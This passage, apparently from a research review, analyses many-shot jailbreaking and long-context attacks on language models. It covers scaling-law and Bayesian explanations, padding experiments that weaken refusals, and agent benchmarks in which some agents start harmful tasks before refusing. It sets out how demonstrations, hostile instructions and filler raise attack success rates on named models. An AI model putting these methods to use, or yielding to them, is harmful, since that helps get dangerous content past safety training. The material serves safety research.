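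Neither result directly contradicts the power law for NLL. Ou and colleagues counted exact matches, so a model could score lower by wording or formatting a correct answer differently. The harmless tasks also require the model to work out the right answer, whereas a jailbreak mainly has to stop it refusing. But in tests by Chen and colleagues, the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking on Llama 3.1 8B also stopped rising after 64 shots, so an attacker cannot assume that the longest prompt works best.

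### Forecasting longer prompts

Anil and colleagues hope to make forecasts from power laws, but their data covers a short range. Their NLL plot for harmful requests covers 1 to 64 shots, and the one for personality questions extends to somewhat more than 128. A million-token window fits about 2,900 demonstrations, which is 45 times the maximum in the harmful-request plot.

Over such a short range, quite different curves can look the same. For example, two invented curves, 300 + 260·n^(−0.1) and 560·n^(−0.0413), differ by less than 1% from one shot to 64, so ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. Yet the first never falls below 300, while the second approaches zero. At 2,900 shots they are only about 4% apart, but because NLL is a logarithm, the scored answer is more than a million times as probable under the second curve as under the first.

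The exponent may also change as the prompt grows. In a different attack, best-of-N jailbreaking, someone sends many slightly altered versions of a request until one works. Earlier studies had described its success as a power law in the number of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) measured the exponent separately at each scale and found that it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, with no sign of leveling off. This result concerns repeated attempts rather than demonstrations in a prompt, so it doesn't refute the law for many-shot jailbreaking, but it shows how a forecast based on a constant exponent can fail.

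Models may also behave differently when their context window is nearly full. Arora and colleagues filled each model's window with examples and found that many models got worse near the end. They discarded the last 10% of every window before fitting their curves, so their results don't cover the longest prompts an attacker could send.

Testing a deployed model directly is affordable. The longest input that GPT-6 Astra accepts costs about $18, so a test of 200 requests at that length would cost around $3,600. A fitted curve is more useful for comparing versions of a model at the same lengths, or for estimating the risk of a longer context window before a developer builds it.

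## Explanations of the power law

The fitted formula describes how the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers falls as an attacker adds demonstrations, but it doesn't explain why. Anil and colleagues derive a power law from how a language model's internal mechanisms could average over many examples. Other groups ignore those mechanisms and treat the prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. Neither explanation fully reproduces the measured curves.

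### Averaging over the demonstrations

Most current language models are transformers, networks built around a mechanism called attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the information from those tokens. A head that attends equally to n demonstrations therefore gives each a weight of 1/n.

Anil and colleagues propose a toy model with three stages. The early layers condense each shot into a vector (a list of numbers) at the shot's last token. One head in a middle layer averages those vectors. The remaining layers use the average and the final question to produce an answer, with no other information about the demonstrations. If the prompt pairs "banana" with "yellow" and "grass" with "green" and then ends on "sky", the average would represent something like "name the colour". In earlier experiments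 with about ten shots, researchers found compact vectors representing the task inside real models, and the toy model simplifies that finding.

Call the vector from shot i vᵢ. The head's output is

hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

If the attacker draws the shots at random from one large pool, the vectors have a mean v and a covariance Σ, which describes how much they vary. Their average hₙ also has mean v, but its covariance is Σ/n, so it approaches v as the prompt grows.

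Let x stand for the final question and f(x + hₙ) for the probability that the attack succeeds. When hₙ is close to v, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates f by its value, slope and curvature at x + v. Writing e for the gap hₙ − v:

f(x + hₙ) ≈ f(x + v) + D·e + ½ eᵀHe

D holds the slopes of f and H its curvatures. The next step is to average over all possible selections of shots. The slope term disappears, because e is as likely to push one way as the other on average. The curvature term remains, because squared deviations do not cancel, and their size is set by Σ/n:

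E[f] ≈ f(x + v) + Tr(HΣ) / (2n)

Tr(HΣ) is a single number that combines the curvature with the variation between shots. The paper omits the factor of ½, which changes the size of the correction but not the exponent. The gap between the success rate and its limit shrinks as 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. NLL approaches its limit at the same rate, as long as the limiting probability is above zero.

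The limit, f(x + v), can be anything from near zero to near one. If the later layers still produce a refusal 97% of the time when they receive the exact average, success will settle near 3% however many shots are added. The derivation also doesn't guarantee that more shots help, because success falls towards its limit as the prompt grows if Tr(HΣ) is positive.

The toy model also predicts the same exponent for every task, which the data do not support. Anil and colleagues plot their slopes without giving the values, but the axes allow a rough upper bound. Even if the NLL for a category of harmful requests fell across the whole plotted range, from 560 at 1 shot to 400 at 64 shots, the slope on the log-log plot would be only 0.08.

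A high floor can make a slope look shallow, so a shallow slope alone doesn't rule out an exponent of 1. The shape of the curve is harder to reconcile with that exponent. With an exponent of 1, about 89% of the fall between 1 and 64 shots happens by the eighth shot, compared with only about half on a nearly straight line with a slope of 0.08. For the personality questions, the plots span several powers of ten in roughly 128 shots, which suggests slopes steeper than 1. The paper also reports that exponents vary with model size, which nothing in the toy model explains.

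A second version of the toy model allows for attention to the marker at the start of the prompt. With few shots, this marker takes a large share of the head's attention, and its share shrinks as demonstrations arrive. If c is the marker's weight relative to one shot, then

hₙ − v = (v_start − v) / (1 + n/c)

This again gives an exponent of 1 for long prompts. It also has the same form as the bounded power law from the previous section, with n_c equal to c and α fixed at 1.

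Arora and colleagues conclude that the toy model cannot capture the real mechanism, because formulas that level off at both low and high shot counts fit real models better. Their objection holds against the first version, whose formula goes to infinity at zero shots, but not against the start-marker version, which has a finite value there. The fixed exponent is a bigger problem for both versions. Anil and colleagues left testing the mechanism to future work.

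### The prompt as evidence

A model trained on a large share of the internet has learned to continue many kinds of writing, including dialogues with cautious assistants and dialogues with reckless ones. To predict the next line, it has to infer which kind the text is. Hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant answers every harmful question are strong evidence that this assistant will answer the next one too.

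Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating on such evidence. In its simplest form, the model chooses between two hypotheses, a compliant speaker and a refusing one:

odds after n shots = prior odds × rⁿ

The prior odds are the odds, before any demonstrations, that the speaker is compliant. The likelihood ratio, r, is how many times more probable a demonstration is from a compliant speaker than from a refusing one.

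Suppose safety training has reduced the prior odds to one in a million. If each shot doubles the odds, they are about even after 20 shots, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If each shot raises the odds by only 10%, it takes about 145 shots to make them even.

If each shot doubles the odds that the speaker is compliant, the probability rises suddenly, from about 0.1% after 10 shots to 99.9% after 30. The attack's success rate on Claude 2.0 also stayed near zero before it climbed.

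This account also predicts that lowering the prior odds only adds a fixed number of shots. If further training cuts the odds by a factor of 1,000, the attacker needs 10 more shots if each one doubles the odds, or about 72 more if each raises them by 10%. Under the fitted power law, doubling the intercept instead multiplies the required number of shots. A developer deciding whether a more resistant starting point is enough would get very different answers from the two formulas.

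### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a theorem a year before Anthropic announced many-shot jailbreaking. They give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = w·P_bad + (1 − w)·P_good

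Here w is the weight of the badly behaved source before any prompt. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The weight w is above zero, so training has made the behaviour rare but has not removed it.
- The bad source has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever text comes before.
- Each new sentence from the bad source supplies, on average, more than β units of evidence that it did not come from the good one. The unit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so β units multiply the odds by e^β.

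If these hold, then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. The prompt needs at most this many sentences:

(1/β) · (log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

The prompt's length depends on the logarithm of w, so making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log 1/w and 5 to 20 for β, based on experiments on Meta's Llama models. With ε set to 0.1, these values give prompts of roughly one to seven sentences.

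The mixture is an easy assumption, since a developer could in principle split any model's output by training source. The assumption about β is much stronger, because it requires every additional sentence to remain informative even after the prompt has made the speaker's character obvious. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model to check this, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used it as a stand-in.

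Text from this stand-in shifted the ordinary chat version of Llama 2 13B towards the bad behaviour within a few sentences, close to the theory's estimate of three. Adding a standard instruction to behave well delayed the shift by about one sentence. The behaviours were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so the experiment doesn't show that a few sentences would extract dangerous instructions.

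The theorem shows that a suitable prompt exists, but the proof builds it by sampling from the bad source, which an attacker cannot access directly. Many-shot jailbreaking matches this construction fairly well, because a model without safety training can write the demonstrations. The invented conversation also contains no well-behaved replies from the target model. In a real conversation, according to another of Wolf and colleagues' theorems, such replies count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to supply more text to overcome them.

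The theorem's guarantee applies only if the required prompt fits in the context window. Wolf and colleagues note that length limits could in theory protect a well-trained model, but with a constant β the protection is very weak. A 4,096-token window holds about 200 sentences of 20 tokens. With β at 5, the required prompt would exceed this window only if w were below roughly 10^−434. Even then, a shorter prompt might work, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the length needed.

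These estimates are hard to reconcile with the results for Claude 2.0. Each demonstration in those tests was about 340 tokens long, or perhaps 17 sentences. At 5 units of evidence per sentence, one or two demonstrations should have been enough, yet the model still refused almost everything after eight of them. Either the demonstrations were much weaker evidence than the stand-in's text, or each one added less than the one before.

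### A Bayesian formula for the learning curve

Arora and colleagues used the same reasoning to derive a curve that researchers can fit to measurements. For two hypotheses, with the letters changed to avoid confusion with earlier formulas, it is:

p(n) = (ρₜ·Pₜ^(sn+1) + ρₒ·Pₒ^(sn+1)) / (ρₜ·Pₜ^(sn) + ρₒ·Pₒ^(sn))

Here p(n) is the probability of the demonstrated kind of answer after n shots. The model gives that answer with probability Pₜ conditional on the prompt showing the target behaviour, and Pₒ conditional on it showing something else. The prior probabilities of the two cases are ρₜ and ρₒ. The coefficient s adjusts for how informative a shot is, since some demonstrations are longer or clearer than others.

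The formula is a weighted average of Pₜ and Pₒ. Each shot multiplies the odds, meaning the ratio of Pₜ's weight to Pₒ's, by (Pₜ/Pₒ)^s. If Pₜ is 0.8, Pₒ is 0.4 and s is 1, each shot doubles the odds, as in the example above, and the probability rises from close to 0.4 towards a maximum of 0.8. The derivation treats all the shots as identical to keep the algebra simple.

In the previous section's comparison, this formula was clearly best only at predicting small models' curves from the first 5% of the points. When the fit used the first 10%, its average error was 4.4%, slightly worse than the simple power law's 4.2%.

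On real models, every formula did worst on the harmful requests, which came from HarmBench. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Bayesian formula's error was between 1.5% and 2.4% on the three personality tests and 19% on HarmBench. Across all seven models, its average error on HarmBench was 62%, compared with 66% for the simple power law. These tests scored only a fixed opening phrase of a compliant answer, and the models' context windows held at most 8,192 tokens, so the tests are weak evidence about how any formula would perform on a dangerous request with hundreds of long demonstrations.

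### Suppressing a behaviour and bringing it back

The advantage of the Bayesian formula is that its constants have meanings. Fine-tuning could lower the prior, so the model rarely starts in the unwanted mode, or it could damage the model's knowledge of how to behave in that mode. Demonstrations can overcome a low prior but cannot easily restore lost knowledge.

Arora and colleagues tested this on small transformers with up to 114 million parameters. They trained the models on symbols from five random processes, each standing for a different behaviour. They then fine-tuned each model on output from only one process and gave it prompts containing examples from the other four.

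A small amount of fine-tuning greatly lowered the prior for the four unwanted processes but left the model's knowledge of them largely intact, so examples in the prompt could bring them back. Heavier fine-tuning also damaged that knowledge. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, changed the model's knowledge more than ordinary fine-tuning did, and even reduced the probabilities for the process it was supposed to favour.

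They then fitted the formula to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and to the Instruct version, which Meta tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The Instruct version had lower priors for unsafe behaviours, but with enough shots the estimated probability it gave the unsafe mode still approached 1. Arora and colleagues conclude that the tuning lowered the priors without making the behaviours harder to learn from the prompt.

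Their own fitted constants suggest a more complicated explanation. On HarmBench, the ceiling Pₜ was 0.85 for the base model and 0.39 for the Instruct version, so the tuning appears to have limited how often the model would produce the compliant opening, even when the examples in the prompt had their full effect. The coefficient s rose from 0.015 to 0.035 on HarmBench but fell from 0.155 to 0.064 on the psychopathy questions. The base model performed worse on longer prompts, which makes the two versions harder to compare.

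Wolf and colleagues conjecture instead that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so that each bad example would move the odds further. They base this on experiments in which the estimated β was about five times higher for the chat model than for a model without that training. If they are right, judging the training by the lower prior alone would overstate how much protection it provides.

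Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners, since the rival formulas fitted about as well.

### Why simple updating doesn't give a power law

The two-hypothesis example produces a very different curve from a power law with no floor. In the example, the odds of refusal shrink by the same factor with every shot, while under the power law, NLL shrinks by the same factor each time the number of shots doubles.

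In the earlier case, the prior odds are one in a million and the odds double with each shot. We can assume for simplicity that a compliant speaker always gives the scored answer and a refusing one never does. Going from one shot to two then lowers the NLL by about 5%, from 13.1 to 12.4, while going from 20 to 40 divides it by more than 700,000. On a log-log plot, this curve is almost flat at first and then falls steeply, whereas Anil and colleagues measured something much closer to a straight line.

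The difference matters most for long prompts. If the exponential curve is right, an attack that succeeds half the time will become almost certain to succeed if the prompt gets a little longer, whereas under the power law refusals become rarer only slowly, and the model may still refuse occasionally when the prompt fills the context window.

### Evidence that counts for less each time

One way to reconcile the accounts is to let each additional shot count for less. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build this into the updating rule. They start from the observation that a model's surprise at the nth example, measured as NLL above its floor, falls roughly as n^(−α). Adding up the surprise over N examples gives a total proportional to N^(1−α) if α is below 1. They use this total as the weight of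 the evidence:

log odds = b + γ·N^(1−α)

The constant b is the logarithm of the prior odds, and γ, unrelated to Wolf and colleagues' γ, sets the strength of the evidence. If α is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. The table compares that case with α = 0.5. Both columns start at odds of one in a million and reach about even odds at 20 shots.

| Shots | Compliance with constant evidence | Compliance with shrinking evidence |
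|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 51% | 50% |
| 40 | 99.9999% | 99.7% |
| 80 | over 99.9999% | 99.9999% |

When each additional shot provides less evidence than the last, the rise is more gradual and lowering the prior has a greater benefit. For example, if training cuts the prior odds from one in a million to one in a trillion, the attacker needs 40 shots instead of 20 when every shot provides the same evidence, but 80 when α is 0.5.

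Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no personality questions with up to 128 shots, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards or away from a personality trait. In the formula, steering adds a constant to the log odds, as a change in the prior would, so it should shift the learning curve left or right without changing its shape.

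The experiments matched this prediction over a moderate range of steering strengths. Across five personality datasets, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama's measured probabilities. The formula also predicted the number of shots at which the trait became more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These results support a Bayesian account better than a good curve fit alone would, because steering changed something that should act like the prior and produced the expected shift.

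Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed answers towards chance. In another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The high correlations are also weaker evidence of forecasting ability than they look, because the team tested its predictions on held-out steering strengths, not held-out prompt lengths, so it had already fitted its predictive model to data from the full range of shots. The questions were about personality, where models change their answers quickly, not about dangerous instructions.

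The formula also doesn't quite reproduce the power law it starts from. When compliance is likely, the predicted NLL is close to e^(−b − γN^(1−α)), which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but eventually faster than any power law. In the table's second column, the NLL falls by a factor of about 200 from 20 to 40 shots and by a factor of more than 3,000 from 40 to 80. A power law would give the same factor both times. Bigelow and colleagues' proposal therefore brings the two accounts closer together but doesn't fully reconcile them.

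Wolf and colleagues also note that their proof can be relaxed to cover shrinking evidence, with β falling towards zero as a power law, which may change how the required prompt length depends on the prior. If the evidence from the nth shot shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the total grows without limit and a long enough prompt can overcome any prior. If it shrinks faster, for example as 1/n², the total never passes a fixed value, and a sufficiently low prior would protect the model at any prompt length.

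### Averages and wording

A power law could also come from averaging across requests, even if each demonstration lowers the chance of refusal for a given request by a constant proportion. If one demonstration halves that chance for some requests but lowers it by only about 9% for others, then 10 more demonstrations reduce it to 0.1% of its starting value in the first group and 39% in the second. Nearly all the remaining refusals then come from the second group, so the average falls more slowly than it did at first. If the rates of decline vary widely across requests, this slowing can continue over many demonstrations. If those rates follow a gamma distribution, the average is exactly (1 + n/n_c)^(−α), the bounded power law with no floor.

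*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* describes a similar averaging effect when an attacker repeats the same prompt. It is not yet known whether this effect explains many-shot jailbreaking. Bigelow and colleagues found that their formula fits average behaviour better than raw results, so their data do not show whether evidence shrinks within each prompt or only appears to shrink in the average.

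For long answers, the measured NLL may also reflect more than the choice between complying and refusing. If the prior probability of a compliant speaker is one in a million, raising it to 1 can lower the NLL of an answer by at most 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. The NLL curves for harmful requests appear to fall by several tens. Explaining a drop of 40 this way would require a prior of about one in 10^17.

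A more likely explanation is that the model is also learning how the answers are written. The same helpful-only model wrote all the demonstrations and the scored answers, so each shot provides information about the answers' length, layout and phrasing. That learning could follow a power law while the decision to comply follows a much steeper curve. This explanation cannot account for the power law on yes-or-no questions, where there is almost no wording to learn. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would need to track the chance of refusal for each request separately over hundreds of shots.

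## How length alone weakens refusals

The explanations in the previous section attribute many-shot jailbreaking to what the demonstrations contain. But every demonstration also makes the prompt longer, and length might weaken refusals by itself. Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing the harmful demonstrations with harmless or meaningless text of the same length.

### Padding in place of demonstrations

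The researchers ran their main tests on six open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt consisted of an opening instruction, up to 128,000 tokens of filler and one of 50 harmful requests. They kept only requests that Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o had refused without filler. They ran each test five times, shuffling the filler each time, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies.

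The harmful shots came from public datasets. Other prompts contained ordinary questions and answers, a single question and answer repeated hundreds of times, essays by the programmer Paul Graham, or meaningless Latin-like placeholder text. The opening instruction was either neutral or one of two hostile ones, which are themselves jailbreaks.

When prompts combined a hostile instruction with harmful shots, attacks tended to succeed most often at roughly 512 to 1,024 tokens, then less often, then more often again near 128,000 tokens. The pattern is clearest for Llama 3.1 70B, which answered 3% of the requests with no shots and 49% with two. It answered about 4% or fewer with 8 to 256 shots, and 85% with 512 shots, which filled the context window.

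With the neutral instruction, success stayed near zero until the prompt approached the limit, then jumped on some models. Qwen2.5 7B went from 10% at 256 shots to 92% at 512, and Llama 3.1 70B went from 4% to 78%. Qwen2.5 14B reached 22% and Qwen2.5 72B reached 4%, while the two smaller Llama models still refused every request.

The table shows the results when one of the hostile instructions accompanied 128,000 tokens of a single kind of filler. The "none" column gives the success rate without filler.

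| Model | None | Harmful shots | Harmless shots | One harmless shot repeated | Meaningless shots | Essays | Meaningless prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 87% | 71% | 8% | 10% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36% | 14% | 4% | 0% | 12% | 16% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 5% | 9% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 4% | 0% | 5% |
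| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 85% | 33% | 85% | 76% | 15% | 95% |

Only Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B became much more likely to comply when the context window was full. On Llama 3.1 70B, meaningless prose worked better than harmful shots, and one harmless exchange repeated 512 times worked as well as 512 different harmful ones. On Qwen2.5 7B, harmful shots worked best, and most of the meaningless or repeated filler made little difference. On Qwen2.5 14B, every kind of filler made the hostile instruction less effective.

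At shorter lengths, harmless text sometimes weakened refusals more than harmful shots did. Llama 3.1 8B never answered more than 10% of the requests when given the same set of harmful shots as in the table, but it answered 44% after about 8,000 tokens of harmless essays and 40% after eight meaningless exchanges (about 2,000 tokens). Both rates fell back to 4% or less by the end of the window.

Kim and colleagues conclude that context length matters more than the number, topic or harmfulness of the shots. Their best evidence comes from filling the same 128,000 tokens with 128 long shots, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. The success rates for Llama 3.1 70B were 88%, 85% and 80%, so using 16 times as many shots did not make the attack more successful. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rates were 92%, 87% and 64%.

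At other lengths, the same experiment supports the opposite conclusion. In prompts of about 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 68% of the requests after 128 short shots and 6% after 8 long ones. Kim and colleagues describe this as a difference in when the decline begins. But the number of shots plainly mattered at that length, and prompt length cannot explain the gap.

### What these comparisons can isolate

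Kim and colleagues tested harmless and meaningless filler only alongside a hostile instruction, so those tests measure whether padding strengthens another attack, not whether it defeats refusals on its own. With the neutral instruction, they tested only harmful shots.

Some of the effect also has little to do with length. A single harmless exchange of only about 250 tokens raised Llama 3.1 70B's compliance from 3% to 83%. The format may matter more here, because an answered question, even an innocent one, shows the assistant already cooperating. Kim and colleagues suggest that models pick up a general tendency to respond from such examples. That would still be in-context learning, but the lesson would be much weaker than the one Anil and colleagues had in mind. This doesn't explain the effect of the meaningless prose, which contains no questions or answers.

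The dip at middle lengths could occur because the hostile instruction influences the model less as the prompt grows. The instruction is at the start of the prompt, so every added shot moves it further from the request. If this explanation is right, padding can weaken an attack as well as a safeguard, which would fit the results for Qwen2.5 14B.

Harmful shots may have had little success on the smaller Llama models because the models had learned to recognise them, while harmless text went undetected. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking. A comparison with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such training, supports this explanation. The base model was more vulnerable to harmful shots than to harmless ones, as the demonstration account predicts. After instruction tuning, the model was more resistant to harmful shots but less resistant to harmless ones.

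Gemini 1.5 Pro also behaved more as that account predicts. Kim and colleagues tested it with its safety filters off. At 512 shots, it answered 31% of the requests when the shots were harmful and 3% when they were copies of one harmless exchange.

Anil and colleagues found evidence that content matters on Claude 2.0 too. Shots about discrimination alone failed to produce answers about deception, but shots on a mixture of other topics succeeded. Prompts with the same number of shots are about equally long, so length cannot explain the difference. Kim and colleagues found little difference between topics, and they suggest that their result differs because their shots came from a different source. A model without safety training wrote the shots for the Claude tests, whereas theirs came from public datasets that their target models may have encountered before.

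The two teams also relied mainly on different measures, Anil and colleagues on negative log-likelihood (NLL) for their scaling law and Kim and colleagues on the attack success rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, Kim and colleagues found that NLL fell steadily as they added shots, while the success rate stayed close to zero at most lengths. They also point out that NLL tends to fall in longer contexts generally, so part of the decline that Anil and colleagues measured could be unrelated to harmful content. Measuring NLL on the same model with harmless filler would show how much of the decline is unrelated.

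The numbers are rough. With 50 requests, each one accounts for two percentage points, and the sampling error for a rate near 50% is about seven points. Shuffling the filler five times doesn't reduce that error, because the requests stay the same. When the team repeated a single harmless exchange, the result for Llama 3.1 70B had a standard deviation of 16 points across runs, probably because different runs repeated different exchanges. The judge's instructions also focused on whether the model agreed or refused, so a cooperative but useless reply could count as a success.

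The evidence that length alone weakens refusals is strong for two models near the end of their context windows and weak elsewhere. There is stronger evidence that demonstrations are not the only cause, because if they were, meaningless prose would not have weakened refusals.

### Later tests with harmless text

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that long harmless text raised the attack success rate on HarmBench requests for three of four models. The rate rose most for Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.7% to 58.8%, and fell slightly for Mistral 7B, from 58% to 54.5%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only closed model of the four, it rose a little, from 23% to 29%.

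The results are more complicated for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps by calling outside tools, such as a search engine or an email account. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded the inputs of four models with up to 200,000 tokens, and up to 800,000 for one of them. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful tasks and harmless counterparts. Its tools are simulated, so the agents' actions have no effect outside the test. To make sure that models didn't fail just because the tasks were hard, they chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first.

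The table gives their results for padding made of random tokens.

| Model | Advertised window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to somewhere between 10% and 40% | Fell to zero at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 points |
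| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Very high at every length tested | Stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens |

Grok 4 Fast has a range because the paper's figures conflict. The abstract gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the results section puts it at half its original value, which would be 40%.

The same padding therefore moved refusal rates in opposite directions on two models, and neither change clearly made the model safer or less safe. Grok 4 Fast refused less often in long contexts, but its completion of both harmless and harmful tasks collapsed, mostly between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, so the drop in refusals was not much use to an attacker. GPT-4.1 nano refused more often, but Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of those refusals. Its refusal rate was lower at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its performance was still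 getting worse.

The kind of padding also affected GPT-4.1 nano's scores on harmful tasks. It scored highest with unrelated fiction, followed by encyclopedia and textbook passages on related topics, then random tokens, and lowest with descriptions of other tasks that it had to ignore.

Hadeliya and colleagues also distinguish agents that refuse immediately from agents that start work and refuse later. Late refusals were a small share of the total, but that share grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast. A chatbot that refuses in its second paragraph has usually done no harm, but an agent may already have run searches or sent data by the time it stops.

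The team accessed some models through intermediary services, which can add their own safety filters, so part of the difference between models may come from the provider. To limit costs, the team tested no Claude models.

### Benchmarks built from long documents

Random tokens isolate the effect of length, but people are unlikely to give them to a model. Two groups have built tests from more realistic material, and both named their papers *LongSafety*.

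*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) had 46 annotators collect web documents on sensitive subjects and write instructions about them that could lead a model to give an unsafe answer. The 1,543 cases average 5,424 words of context, which is short by current standards. The team tested 16 models with each instruction alone and then with its document.

All 16 models gave safe answers less often when the document was present, but part of the drop comes from the scoring. In the long version, Lu and colleagues put the instruction before the document in one prompt and after it in another, and counted a case as safe only if both replies were. A model that was safe 80% of the time in each order would score only 64% if the two results were independent. The third column in the table squares the safe rate for the instruction alone, which gives the long score a model would get if the document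 had no effect and the two replies were independent.

| Model | Instruction alone | Same rate squared | With document, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 59.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6% | 58.7% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |

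The stricter rule could explain most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not the drops for the two small open models, which fell around 40 points more than the rule alone would lower them. In practice, replies to the same case probably tend to agree, which would make the rule's effect smaller and the real effect of the documents larger.

A document adds both length and subject matter, so Lu and colleagues ran two further tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 models. One kept the length constant and varied the content. All the models were least safe with the original, relevant document, and about as safe with random words as with documents on other subjects. The relevant document made a large difference for the GPT-4o models and a fairly small one for the Llama models.

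The other test used 200 cases with more than 8,000 words of context, cutting the documents to various lengths and keeping the most relevant paragraphs each time. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The GPT-4o models lost most of their safety in the first 500 words and barely changed after that. Longer versions contained a smaller proportion of highly relevant text, so the continued decline of the Llama models looks like a real effect of length. For GPT-4o, the presence of relevant text seems to matter more than its length.

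*LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used much longer inputs, averaging 41,900 tokens. Its test, LongSafetyBench, has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions on ten tasks, such as counting the crimes in a text or answering a leading question about a document. Each question has one safe and relevant option, and the score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks it.

Length made little difference on this test. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.2 when the team cut inputs at 32,000 tokens, 48.8 at 64,000 and 49.3 at 128,000. Across the same limits, Llama 3.2 3B fell from 48.8 to 43.7, while Qwen2.5 7B stayed between 49 and 52. The other three models moved by less than a point.

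This is weaker evidence against a length effect than it first appears. The limits only capped the length, and since the average was below 42,000 tokens, many questions must have been the same under the two higher limits. Multiple-choice questions also test whether a model can recognise a safe answer. A model that picks the right option from a list may still write the unsafe answer when asked directly.

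### Why length might weaken a refusal

Researchers have proposed three main causes, and each predicts something different.

Dilution is the simplest explanation. A 50-token request makes up 5% of a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.04% of a 128,000-token one. Since a model's attention weights must add up to one, more text could leave less weight for the words that would trigger a refusal. Shah and colleagues suggest that text related to the request draws attention away from it, while unrelated text gets little attention and so weakens refusals less.

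Share of the prompt can't be all that matters, because fillers of the same length had different effects. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 95% of the requests after meaningless prose and 15% after essays. Simple dilution also doesn't explain the peak, dip and rebound as prompts got longer, since it predicts a steady change with length. Models can find one altered line in a novel, so a small share doesn't make text invisible. The version of dilution that depends on relevance fits the GPT-4o results from Lu and colleagues, but it doesn't easily explain why meaningless text worked on Llama 3.1 70B. None of these teams measured attention directly, and Kim and colleagues list doing so as future work.

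Refusals could instead weaken because the examples in safety training are too short. If nearly all of them pair a brief request with a brief refusal, the model may not have learned to refuse when the same request comes with a hundred pages of other material. In that case, refusals should fail at lengths where the model still handles ordinary tasks well, and adding long examples to the safety training should help.

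Huang and colleagues tested the second prediction. They trained models on two versions of their own safety data, one with the long documents and one with the same questions and answers but no documents. They added general training on long texts to both, so that all the models had practice with length. The table shows scores on LongSafetyBench.

| Model | Before training | Safety data without documents | Safety data with documents |
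|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4 | 59.1 | 63.7 |

The long examples worked better, which supports the theory. But the short ones produced more than 60% of the improvement on both models, so most of what a model learns from short safety examples carries over to long inputs. The benchmark also shares half of its tasks with the full training data, and the results come from multiple-choice questions, not refusals.

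The remaining possibility is that models work less well over long distances, and refusing is one of many abilities that suffer. In that case, performance on harmless tasks should fall at the same lengths, as Hadeliya and colleagues found for Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1 nano. A general decline could also explain why the rebound in Kim and colleagues' tests came so close to the limit. They ran the Qwen models with YaRN, which stretches a model's encoding of word positions so that it can accept longer inputs. A model may behave erratically near the edge of the extended range, and Arora and colleagues also saw many models get worse there.

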